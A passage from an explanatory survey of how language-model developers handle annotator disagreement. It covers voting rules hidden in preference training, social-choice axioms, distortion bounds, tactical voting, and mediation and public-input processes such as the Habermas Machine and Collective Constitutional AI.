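| Every rating kept, reduced to two points | 0.198 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. But averaging did almost as well, and an average hides disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority voting on a five-point scale than for keeping disagreement. When three people give three different ratings, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. This could explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating.

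The amount of data also differed. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response. The unanimous set probably contained only about 260 of the 1,761 responses, which may be why training on it worked so badly.

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than the two-point one. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers and dropped the neutral answers from the two-point version. The result therefore measures the loss from discarding detail in answers already collected. People who saw only two options might have answered differently.

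Finally, the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness at once, using either DPO or the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. Training with DPO on toxicity alone lowered toxicity by 0.243. DPO's advantage may not hold elsewhere, because in the Community Alignment experiments GRPO came close to DPO on varied answers and beat it on ordinary ones.

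Lower toxicity does not show that a model represents people better. A chatbot that politely refused every question would produce almost no toxic text but would represent hardly anyone. Women's ratings produced less toxic models than men's, but a developer who left men out for that reason would represent men worse. To test representation, the researchers would have to compare the models with ratings from each group that they had left out of training, or ask members of each group to judge the models' new responses. In the experiments on handling disagreement, they did neither and measured only toxicity.

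### What a dataset permits

The choice of method depends largely on what the developer recorded when collecting the data.

| What the dataset contains | What it permits | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One winner per pair, no identifiers | A spread inferred from similar pairs | How far people differ on a given pair |
| Several votes per pair | Soft labels | Who is in the minority |
| Several graded votes per pair | The mean-and-variance model of Zhang and colleagues | Whether the same people disagree each time |
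| Identifiers and several choices per person | Latent-preference models | Whether the types are real groups |
| Dozens of judgements per person | A score for each annotator, and juries | The views of people outside the pool |
| Annotators' backgrounds | A model for each group, and reweighting | Differences within each group |

MultiPref has four graded votes per pair and about 225 pairs per annotator, which is enough data for soft labels, spreads, types and individual scores. The original HelpSteer2 release gives only average scores, so it can't be used for methods that need individual votes. The data from Ali and colleagues suit group models, but five responses per person are too few to learn much about an individual.

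Soft labels are the sensible starting point for a developer with several votes per pair, since they need no new software and the developer can compare them directly with majority labels. Latent types and individual scores are worth the extra work only if the developer will use them, for example to let users steer the chatbot or to choose a jury. A chatbot that must give everyone the same answer still needs a rule for combining the scores.

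None of these methods can recover a preference for something annotators never saw, as Wu and Bodhwani point out.

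## Choosing a rule when one model must serve everyone

When annotators want different answers and a chatbot can give only one, choosing between them requires a rule. Ordinary preference training already applies a voting rule, whether or not the developer intended it.

Suppose a grieving user writes to a chatbot that could send one of three replies. Reply A offers secular comfort, B offers the same comfort and mentions prayer, and C is mostly a prayer. Sixty percent of annotators rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other replies 60–40, so it is the majority winner, but standard training gives B the highest score.

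### The voting rule inside the Bradley–Terry model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the model's input doesn't include what makes annotators differ, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
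| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The loss is lowest when B scores 0.31 above A, and A scores 1.24 above C. These scores predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A. One score per reply can't fit all three comparisons, and B's unanimous win over C pushes B's score above A's. With a drift penalty of 0.1, a chatbot that was equally likely to write A or B would, after training on these scores, write B about 95% of the time it wrote either one.

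If the developer removes C, A wins. The outcome therefore depends on whether the sampled candidates happen to include C, even though nobody ranks it first.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, and unequal comparison frequencies can strongly affect the scores. If annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as each other pair, A would score higher than B. Near-copies of a response, which voting theorists call clones, can also affect the scores. Adding a second version of C raises B's average win rate to 80% and leaves A's at 60%. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), researchers showed in 2025 that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can correct for clones.

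A developer who chooses a label format is also choosing a voting rule. Keeping every vote, or training on soft labels, favours B. If the developer instead merges the votes in each contest into a majority label, A wins both of its contests outright and gets the highest score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count ranks responses by their average value to people if opinions vary around the average in the same way for every response. It can misrank them when some responses divide people more than others, as religious replies may.

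### What other rules would choose

In the table below, each person gets 2 points from their favourite reply, 1 from the next and 0 from the last.

| Rule | Reply | Points for the 60% | Points for the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority winner | A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Borda count | B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Best for the worst-off group | B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| The same, with random choice allowed | A one time in three, otherwise B | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
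| Maximal lottery | A every time | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Proportional choice | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 |

No other reply could defeat the majority winner in a vote, and it wins whether or not C is on the list. But it gives 40% of people the reply they like least. Borda count tends to pick compromises, and here it gives nobody their last choice.

A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group scores each reply by how well it serves each group, then maximises the lowest score. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies this rule to language models. In its small-scale test, one group wanted positive sentences and the other wanted short ones, and the trained model wrote sentences that were both. The result shows that the method can find an answer that satisfies everybody when one exists, but it is a weak test of the rule, which matters most when no such answer exists.

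Sometimes no reply beats every other by majority vote. If three equal groups rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A maximal lottery picks a reply at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other reply or mixture of replies would win more than half of comparisons against it. Here it picks each reply a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested a method based on this rule by training a language model to name a colour. When preferences among three colours formed a cycle, the model learned to name each about 33% of the time.

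Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards the same result. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a distribution of answers, and the winner is the player whose answers people are predicted to prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, for a single prompt and without a drift penalty, the game's solution is a maximal lottery.

A maximal lottery can leave a minority with no share of the answers. When one reply wins every majority contest, the lottery chooses it every time, so the 40% in the example never get the reply they prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that aims to represent groups in proportion to their size.

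### Axioms that standard training breaks

Voting theorists often compare rules by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, the reward model should score it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it should do so.

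In the grief example, Bradley–Terry training satisfies the first axiom because it ranks B above C, but it breaks the second because it ranks B above A although the majority prefers A.

Ge and colleagues prove that both axioms can fail when a reward model must compute scores as a weighted sum of fixed features. The table below shows a numerical version of their construction with six responses. Detail and warmth are measured relative to the last response. A 60% majority likes detail and cares four times as much about warmth, while the other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

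| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers response 5 to response 6, but the reward model scores 6 higher. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over all 15 pairs gives detail a weight of 0.22 and warmth 0.09, mainly because of the large differences between the other responses. Responses 5 and 6 are so similar that putting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. The same failure can occur with any commonly used convex loss function, even if every annotator ranks all the responses.

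Training on majority labels restores majority consistency, but Pareto optimality can then fail. Ge and colleagues show that it can fail under every rule for such reward models that uses only the majority's choice on each pair. Their own rule also uses information about which preferences are unanimous. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the remaining response that wins the most majority contests. It skips any placement that the features don't allow or that would put a response above one that everyone prefers to it. This rule meets both axioms.

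Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not try to outperform existing methods. Real reward models also learn their features during training, so they may learn to tell responses 5 and 6 apart. In real data, a single careless click can break unanimity. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm, which violated the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model and also works on real preference data. The paper leaves open how to run the algorithm efficiently with many responses.

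### How much average benefit a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well a rule serves people on average. They assume that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response, and that the person's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(person prefers A to B) = σ(s × (benefit of A − benefit of B))

The sharpness s is the same for everyone. At s = 5, a person picks the response that benefits them more 99% of the time when the benefits differ by 1, and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1. A rule's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the rule delivers, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the average benefit could be as little as half of the best achievable.

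If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5.0 at s = 10, because comparisons hide how much people care. Suppose s = 5 and 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The other 80% get nothing from the special response and 0.1 from each of the many others. The special response then wins half of its comparisons (0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38%), and so does every other response. Its average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the rest, but the data look the same whichever response is the special one.

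Nash learning achieves this bound for every population and every limit on drift. The policy it produces must win at least half of its comparisons with the best possible policy, which limits how much worse it can be. For large s, standard preference training has a distortion of at least about s, roughly twice the bound, even when nothing holds the chatbot near its starting point. With a limit on drift, its distortion can grow exponentially with s, and so can DPO's.

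In the exponential case, most people love response C and mildly like A, while a tiny minority loves B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. Because of the minority, B loses to C slightly less often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. This misranking matters because the starting model almost never writes C and the drift limit keeps C rare. Training therefore moves the chatbot towards B, which hardly anyone wants.

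The same analysis applies to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, so its top-ranked model could in principle be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. Chatbot Arena also compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, which could make the distortion worse.

All these figures are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how far real chatbots fall short. They also assume that one person's benefit can be compared with another's and that a higher average is better. Someone who cares more about the worst-off group has little reason on these grounds to prefer Nash learning, which would pick A every time in the grief example.

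### Why use voting theory at all

Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions from individual preferences. A developer who trains one model on conflicting judgements must combine them somehow, and every way of combining them favours somebody. Social choice theorists have long studied what different rules do, so a developer can use their work to choose a rule for stated reasons. The argument is conceptual, and the paper contains no new theorems.

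The grief example supports this, because calling the training "learning human preferences" hides that B won because C was on the list. But the theory doesn't identify the right rule. Majority consistency requires A, while many people would call B fairer because everyone finds it acceptable. Whoever picks the axioms is making a moral judgement, though others can now see it and object.

### Rankings hide how much people care

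The 2, 1 and 0 points in the table above are a convention. Suppose the 60% value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. B then averages 0.94 and A averages 0.60. If the 60% value B at 0.1 instead, B's average falls to 0.46, below A's. The rankings are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can pick the option with the highest average value in both.

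The obvious remedy is to ask people for more than a ranking, such as which answers they find acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had 20 Malaysians judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. They give the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people, so a rule that picks a single winner would discard at least one answer that most of them accepted.

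This figure is weaker evidence about Malaysia's plurality than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers. The format is still useful. If the 60% in the grief example find B acceptable and the 40% find A unacceptable, B is the only reply that nobody rejects. Neither a ranking nor a forced choice would have shown this.

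### Whose preferences should count

A rule that protects the worst-off group ignores how large each group is. Suppose 1% of annotators think a passing mention of prayer is worse than none, so they rank the replies C, A, B. If they count as a third group and random choice is allowed, the worst-off group does best when each reply is sent a third of the time. Without the third group, the rule would never send C, which most people rank last.

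This small group is harmless, but another might want the chatbot to tell grieving users that the death was a punishment. Counting strength of feeling has a similar weakness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Gölz and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1 limits this risk because nobody's strength of feeling can count for more than 1.

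A better safeguard is to decide before the vote which responses are eligible. Whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon should not depend on how many people want them or how badly, and a published policy can rule such instructions out. Excluding people for their views is much harder to defend, because it also removes their opinions on everything else.

Developers also have to decide whether to count preferences about what other people receive, because a voting rule doesn't determine which preferences to count. An annotator may want a secular reply for themselves, or may want nobody to get a religious one. If the chatbot's reply affects only the user, there is a good case for counting only what annotators want for themselves. The case is weaker for a letter to a tenant, where the person affected isn't the user.

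### Annotators who vote tactically

Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. The 60% can't raise A's score, but they can lower B's by claiming to prefer C to B. If a third of them do so, B's win rate against C drops from 100% to 80% and its average falls to 60%, level with A, so one more dishonest vote gives A the win.

Majority voting is safer in this example, because the 40% can't change the result however they vote. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every deterministic voting rule with three or more possible winners is open to tactical voting, unless one person decides the result.

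Paid annotators who judge scattered items without knowing how others will vote have little chance or reason to vote tactically. Tactical voting is more of a danger when participants care about the outcome and can organise, for example if a company invites the public to decide how its chatbot should discuss abortion. A developer could make tactical voting harder by not announcing the candidate responses in advance and by recruiting participants at random.

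### Giving different people different answers

Much of the conflict disappears if the chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same reply. If it sends A to the 60% and B to the 40%, everyone gets their favourite and the average rises to 2 points. Many chatbots already store users' instructions and past conversations, which may reveal what each user wants.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning with an algorithm that keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group of users. Someone who belongs to several groups, such as parents and people who work from home, gets a blend of those groups' mixtures. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the mixture of every group the person belongs to. With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single mixture for that group, is within the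 bound that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but increases as the smallest group shrinks.

They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and on ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5, playing 16 personas, gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst, where 1 means the group did as well as it would under its own best mixture.

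| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mixtures for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, learning one mixture for everyone raised average satisfaction but lowered it in several groups, and was worse for the worst-off group than not learning. Random choice did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were false. Brodkey and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model. They also chose the coffee groups after looking at some of the ratings, so the gains might be smaller for groups chosen without seeing any.

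A chatbot that doesn't know its user can offer several answers and let the user choose. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that a model offering k answers can always achieve a win rate of k/(k + 1), or two-thirds for two answers, if it can choose the answers partly at random. Sampling repeatedly from a Nash-trained model doesn't guarantee this rate. In the grief example, the Nash-trained model would give A both times, whereas showing A and B would give everyone their first choice.

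Neither approach removes the need for a common rule. A chatbot has to decide whether to refuse a dangerous request, and it can't let the person making the request choose the policy. Separate answers can also tell people only what their group already believes, which is harmless on a question about coffee but not on one about vaccines. For questions that need one answer, a developer can train a model to predict the share of people who prefer each response in a pair, instead of training it to give each response one score. The developer can then use those predictions to find the Borda winner, the majority winner and the maximal lottery without retraining the model. The choice among these rules matters only for prompts where their results differ, and for those prompts it is worth having annotators talk to each other before anyone counts votes.

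## Mediating between annotators who disagree

A voting rule can only choose among the replies on the list, but annotators' reasons might help someone write a better one. Suppose the annotators who split over the replies to the grieving user explained their choices. Those who wanted secular comfort might say that an unexpected mention of prayer could hurt someone who has lost their faith. The others might say that a religious user would find the secular reply cold. Someone could then write a new reply that offers the same comfort and asks whether the user has a faith or a community to lean on. Both sides might prefer it to any of the replies they ranked.

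Mediation is any process in which people who disagree exchange reasons or revise a shared text before anyone counts votes or decides. The mediator can be a person, software that passes messages, or a language model. Unlike a vote, mediation can change people's judgements and the options they choose from, though the group may still need to vote afterwards. Researchers have tried mediation between annotators judging the same item, between members of a small group writing a joint statement, and between the public and a company that writes a chatbot's rules.

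### Annotators who read each other's reasons

Annotators often disagree because the developer has not decided what the question means. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, observe that rejecting work from annotators who disagree doesn't help here and can punish honest people. In their system, workers who disagree about an item explain their labels, and the crowd then uses those explanations to sort the disputed items into groups. If workers disagree about whether a page on motor insurance is "about cars", the developer receives a group of insurance pages and makes one decision for all of them. This costs more at first than ordinary labelling, but the developer can later change the category's definition without collecting new labels. The same method would suit unclear prompts such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server".

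Revolt leaves the decision to the developer. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, instead tried to get the workers themselves to the right answer. Workers judged whether a sentence states that a person lived in a place, under guidelines with some surprising rules. Anyone who has held national office counts as having lived in the country, for example, but someone who merely works in a city doesn't count as living there. The procedure has three tasks, each of which paid five cents:

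1. A worker answers true or false.
2. If nobody has yet argued for that answer, the worker writes a reason for it.
3. If an argument for the opposite answer is on file, the worker reads it and may switch.

The workers never meet, so they don't have to wait for each other. In one experiment, 51 workers only answered the questions, while 116 also wrote reasons and read an opposing argument.

| Workers | Accuracy |
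|---|---|
| Answered only | 59% |
| Also wrote reasons, before reading an opposing argument | 66% |
| The same workers after reading it | 71% |
| Those among them who usually wrote complex explanations, after reading it | 78% |

More than half of the 12-point gain appeared before the workers had read anyone else's argument. Having to justify an answer may make people more careful, although Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that the longer task attracted or kept better workers. A developer who can't afford a discussion might therefore get much of the benefit by asking workers to give reasons for their answers.

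In the final comparison, at the highest budget, the full procedure with the selected workers reached 84%, compared with 58% for majority voting and 64% for a method from the same family as Dawid–Skene. Hiring more workers without discussion didn't help, because the majority was wrong on many questions. But with discussion, the median worker needed 25 minutes for 20 sentences, up from 15 minutes when answering alone.

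The test has an important weakness. Drapeau and colleagues chose 20 of the most difficult sentences, and the correct answer to all of them was "true", so a worker who answered "true" every time would have scored 100%. Reading arguments may have taught workers how to apply the guidelines to each case, or only that the guidelines count more people as residents than one would expect. A test with equally difficult false sentences could show which they learned.

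### How many people switch, and why

Workers switched answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one written by the researchers. Accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers' arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. If both groups of readers started out equally accurate, these figures imply that about a third of the extra switches went from a right answer to a wrong one. In an early version of the system, bad arguments moved almost as many workers away from the right answer as good ones moved towards it.

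With preferences, there is often no right answer to check the switches against. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, and everyone then reads an argument for the other side. If one in five people switches regardless of the argument, A's share falls to 56% (48 who stay plus 8 who come over). If the arguments for B persuade 46% of their readers, as the researchers' did, and the arguments for A persuade only 20%, as the workers' did, A keeps 32.4 of its 60 points and gains 8, ending at about 40%. B now has the majority because the arguments for it were better written. This may be a fair result if B also had better reasons, but the final vote doesn't show whether it did.

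Selecting annotators for the quality of their arguments adds to the problem. MicroTalk's filter kept workers whose explanations scored above the median on a readability formula at least four times out of five. This improved accuracy on a task with careful rules, but on a matter of taste it would give more influence to people who write long, complicated sentences.

Longer discussions can correct more errors. Chen, Bragg, Chilton and colleagues built Cicero, in which workers argue in real time over several turns. On sentences like those used in MicroTalk, it raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that used argument. On a word-association task with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. These are strong results for tasks with a correct answer, but Cicero needs two workers online at the same time, which is expensive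 to arrange.

Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) point out that the earlier studies, including MicroTalk, mostly measured correctness and assumed that every disagreement can be resolved. Two people may understand each other perfectly and still differ over whether a remark is sarcastic. A discussion that ends without agreement is still useful, because it shows that the split doesn't come from a misreading or a missing fact.

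Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, replaced the other worker in a discussion with a language model that asks Socratic questions to draw out the annotator's reasons and raise other readings. They compared this with live discussion between people on two tasks, detecting sarcasm and finding relations between people and places in text. Annotators considered other readings, changed some labels and became more confident. They were also more accurate on the relation task, which has correct answers. On the sarcasm task, their greater confidence isn't evidence that their labels were better.

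A model is much easier to schedule as a discussion partner than a second annotator, but every annotator then has the same partner. If the model tends to raise one kind of objection, it will bias all the annotators in the same direction, and hiring more of them won't average out the bias. Discussion between people also makes their judgements depend on one another. Five annotators who talk until they agree will have a kappa of 1, whatever the quality of their answer. Measures of agreement are therefore meaningful only for judgements made before the discussion.

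In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to compare pairs of actions by AI assistants, such as two drafts of an email, and to say whether each one revealed private information. Annotators first submitted their labels, their preference and a written reason. They then saw a language model's comparison of which facts appeared in each draft, with no judgement about privacy, and could revise their answers. The comparison can help annotators correct an oversight, such as missing a medical detail in a long message, with less risk of giving them an opinion. Developers who use this method should publish both the first and the revised answers, so that readers can see what changed after annotators read the comparison.

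### From private opinions to a group statement

Annotators in these systems argue about an answer that someone else wrote. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) instead had a language model write statements that people might agree on. Participants wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, then rated statements that a 70-billion-parameter model had written for their group. The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model to predict how much each person would like a statement, given that person's opinion. The system could then write many statements and choose the one with the highest predicted approval across the group.

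More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the model's statements to those of a model that was only prompted to find consensus, and more than 65% of the time they preferred them to the best opinion written by a member of the group. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input, those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so the statements depended on what people had written and weren't generalities that would suit any group.

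The same line of work at Google DeepMind led to the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from a free exchange of reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question.
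2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, using that member's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement. The rule picks the majority winner whenever there is one.
5. The members read the statement and write critiques.
6. The language model drafts new candidates from the opinions, the first statement and the critiques. The second model and the voting rule select among them again, and the members judge the result.

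The members never talk to one another directly. They see each other's views only as the model summarizes them, which protects them from a loud or high-status member but also makes them rely on the summary.

The studies had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Readers also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were study participants, not trained professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the system beats an expert. The system's practical advantage may be that it can process many opinions at once and serve many groups cheaply, even if its statements are only slightly better.

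Participants also changed their views. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that groups were less polarised after the process. Tessler and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the study as a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative UK sample. The replication helps address the concern that the first participants might have been unusual, but the same team ran both studies with the same system.

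To see how minority views were represented, the researchers measured how similar the statements were to each member's writing. Successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. This is evidence against the simplest worry, that the model would write down what most people said and ignore the rest. But similar wording is a weak measure of influence. A statement such as "Some of us worry about the cost, but we support the policy" mentions the minority's concern without changing the policy to address it. A better test would be to ask the minority whether the statement would lead to a decision they could accept.

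*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues, more basically, that deliberation succeeds when it improves what the group knows or how well it reasons, and that satisfaction with a text doesn't measure this. The system drafts statements and revises them after people rate them, so the procedure shows that a model can write text that people rate highly. The criticism is right about the ratings. The changes in opinion are better evidence that the procedure affected people's thinking, but they don't show that the thinking improved. People might converge because they learned from each other's reasons or because they read a fluent statement that seemed to have everyone's support.

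This matters less for a preference dataset than for a referendum. A developer who needs one reply to the grieving user can use a text that both sides accept, even if neither has learned much. If the developer also wants the annotators' reasons, to apply them to other prompts, their approval of the text isn't enough.

### Tests on simulated disputes

Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, so researchers have begun to test mediators on disputes between language models. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer bargain over a new medicine. The mediator follows the conversation and decides when to speak. After each turn, a language model estimates how far the parties agree on each topic. In the hardest setting, where every party puts its own interests first,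 agreement rose by 10.7 percentage points with a mediator designed to look for problems such as anger, bias or misunderstanding, and by 7.0 points with a generic one.

A larger test gives a better idea of what such mediators miss. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, had a model search the web for real disputes and turn them into 40 scenarios in eight domains, from healthcare to international conflict. They kept only those in which the simulated parties failed to agree in three attempts without a mediator. They then varied the parties' bargaining style, emotions, cultural background, number and shared history, and compared each mediated conversation with an unmediated one. If S is the level of agreement at the end, from 0 to 1, then

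consensus gain = (S with mediator − S without) / (1 − S without)

If the parties end at 0.4 without a mediator and at 0.6 with one, the mediator has closed a third of the remaining gap (0.2/0.6). The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34% of the gap on average, and the worst, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, closed 16%. In buying and selling disputes, that Qwen3 model left the parties slightly further apart than they were without a mediator.

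| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Easiest domain | Buying and selling, average gain of 41% |
| Hardest domain | Disputes inside an organisation, 17% |
| Speaking soon after agreement dropped | The two quickest models were among the weakest overall |
| Both parties emotionally reactive | Every mediator did worse |
| Parties with Korean or Chinese profiles | Gains fell as the profiles moved further from US norms |

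In earlier tests, a reported 80–90% of disputes were resolved. Yun and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrow domains and easy conditions of those tests.

None of the eight mediators was among the strongest models available in 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best models could mediate. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played all the parties and scored their agreement. Its scores closely matched those of human experts who checked them (a correlation of 0.82), but the simulated parties are harder to defend as stand-ins for people. *The Deliberative Deficit* argues that language models don't start with the variety of perspectives that makes human deliberation valuable and tend to drift towards a common baseline as they talk. The cultural profiles were summaries of national survey scores added to a prompt, and everyone spoke English. The decline with distance from US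 norms is a reason to test mediators with Korean and Chinese people, but it doesn't show how those people would respond.

Even with human participants, a mediator who persuades the weaker party to give in would also score as well on this measure as one who finds a fair settlement. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure satisfaction, fairness or trust. For annotators, a high consensus gain could mean that the mediator had talked a minority out of its preference.

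### Between the public and the developer

People who answer a developer's questions don't usually see how the developer uses their answers. Three projects have tried to turn the views of a larger public into instructions for a model, and they differ in how much the participants interacted with each other.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed to a constitution for an Anthropic model. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements by other participants and can add their own. They can't reply to one another directly, but they can add a statement that responds to an earlier one. Polis sorts people into groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two. To find statements that both groups supported, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group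 that agreed with it by the share of the other that did.

Suppose 95% of one group and 35% of the other support a statement, while 60% of each group support a second one. If the groups are the same size, the first statement has higher average support (65%) but a lower score, 0.33 (0.95 × 0.35) versus 0.36 (0.60 × 0.60). The rule favours statements that neither group strongly rejects. The researchers turned the chosen statements into principles and trained a model on them using the constitutional method. The model showed less social bias in a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and was about as capable and helpful.

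This is the most complete example of public input reaching a trained model. However, a rule for finding common ground can leave out the principles on which groups disagree. If one group wants the model to put individual liberty first and the other wants it to put the common good first, both statements may be rejected. The model still has to answer questions on which the groups conflict, and its answers will depend on its earlier training or on how it interprets the vaguer principles.

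Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to keep conflicting values and find out how people relate them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, they had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what a good adviser would pay attention to and wrote the answer on a "values card". Participants then saw pairs of cards, each with a story about someone who had moved from the first value to the second, and judged whether that person had become wiser. These judgments form a moral graph, in which each value is a point and an arrow leads from one value to another that people consider wiser in that situation.

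About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value highest. A person can accept that another value is wiser in a particular case without giving up their own, which a vote between two slogans doesn't allow. But a language model wrote both the cards and the stories, and a persuasive story can make a change from either value to the other look like growth. The study ended before any model was trained, so it didn't show whether a chatbot could follow the graph.

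OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported how the company used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The input was the rankings and reasons that later became CoVal. OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the existing Spec, and participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

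OpenAI then tried two ways of using the gaps to propose changes to the Spec. In the first, which was automatic, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher saw that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automatic method missed this, but it can handle far more responses.

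Finally, OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected others as unworkable or wrong in principle. Reviewers considered risks that a participant ranking four answers would not see, such as large-scale political manipulation. They were also less willing to change rules that rank high in the Spec's order of authority.

OpenAI has good reasons to keep some control. A person who thinks one piece of political persuasion is harmless may not have considered the effect of a chatbot writing a million of them. But the participants saw neither the proposals nor OpenAI's objections, so they couldn't respond or change their minds. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, that it concentrated on preferences the crowd shared, and that automation may weaken the legitimacy of the process. It consulted the participants and then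 made the decision itself. To mediate, it could have returned the rejected proposals to some of them with its reasons and asked for a response.

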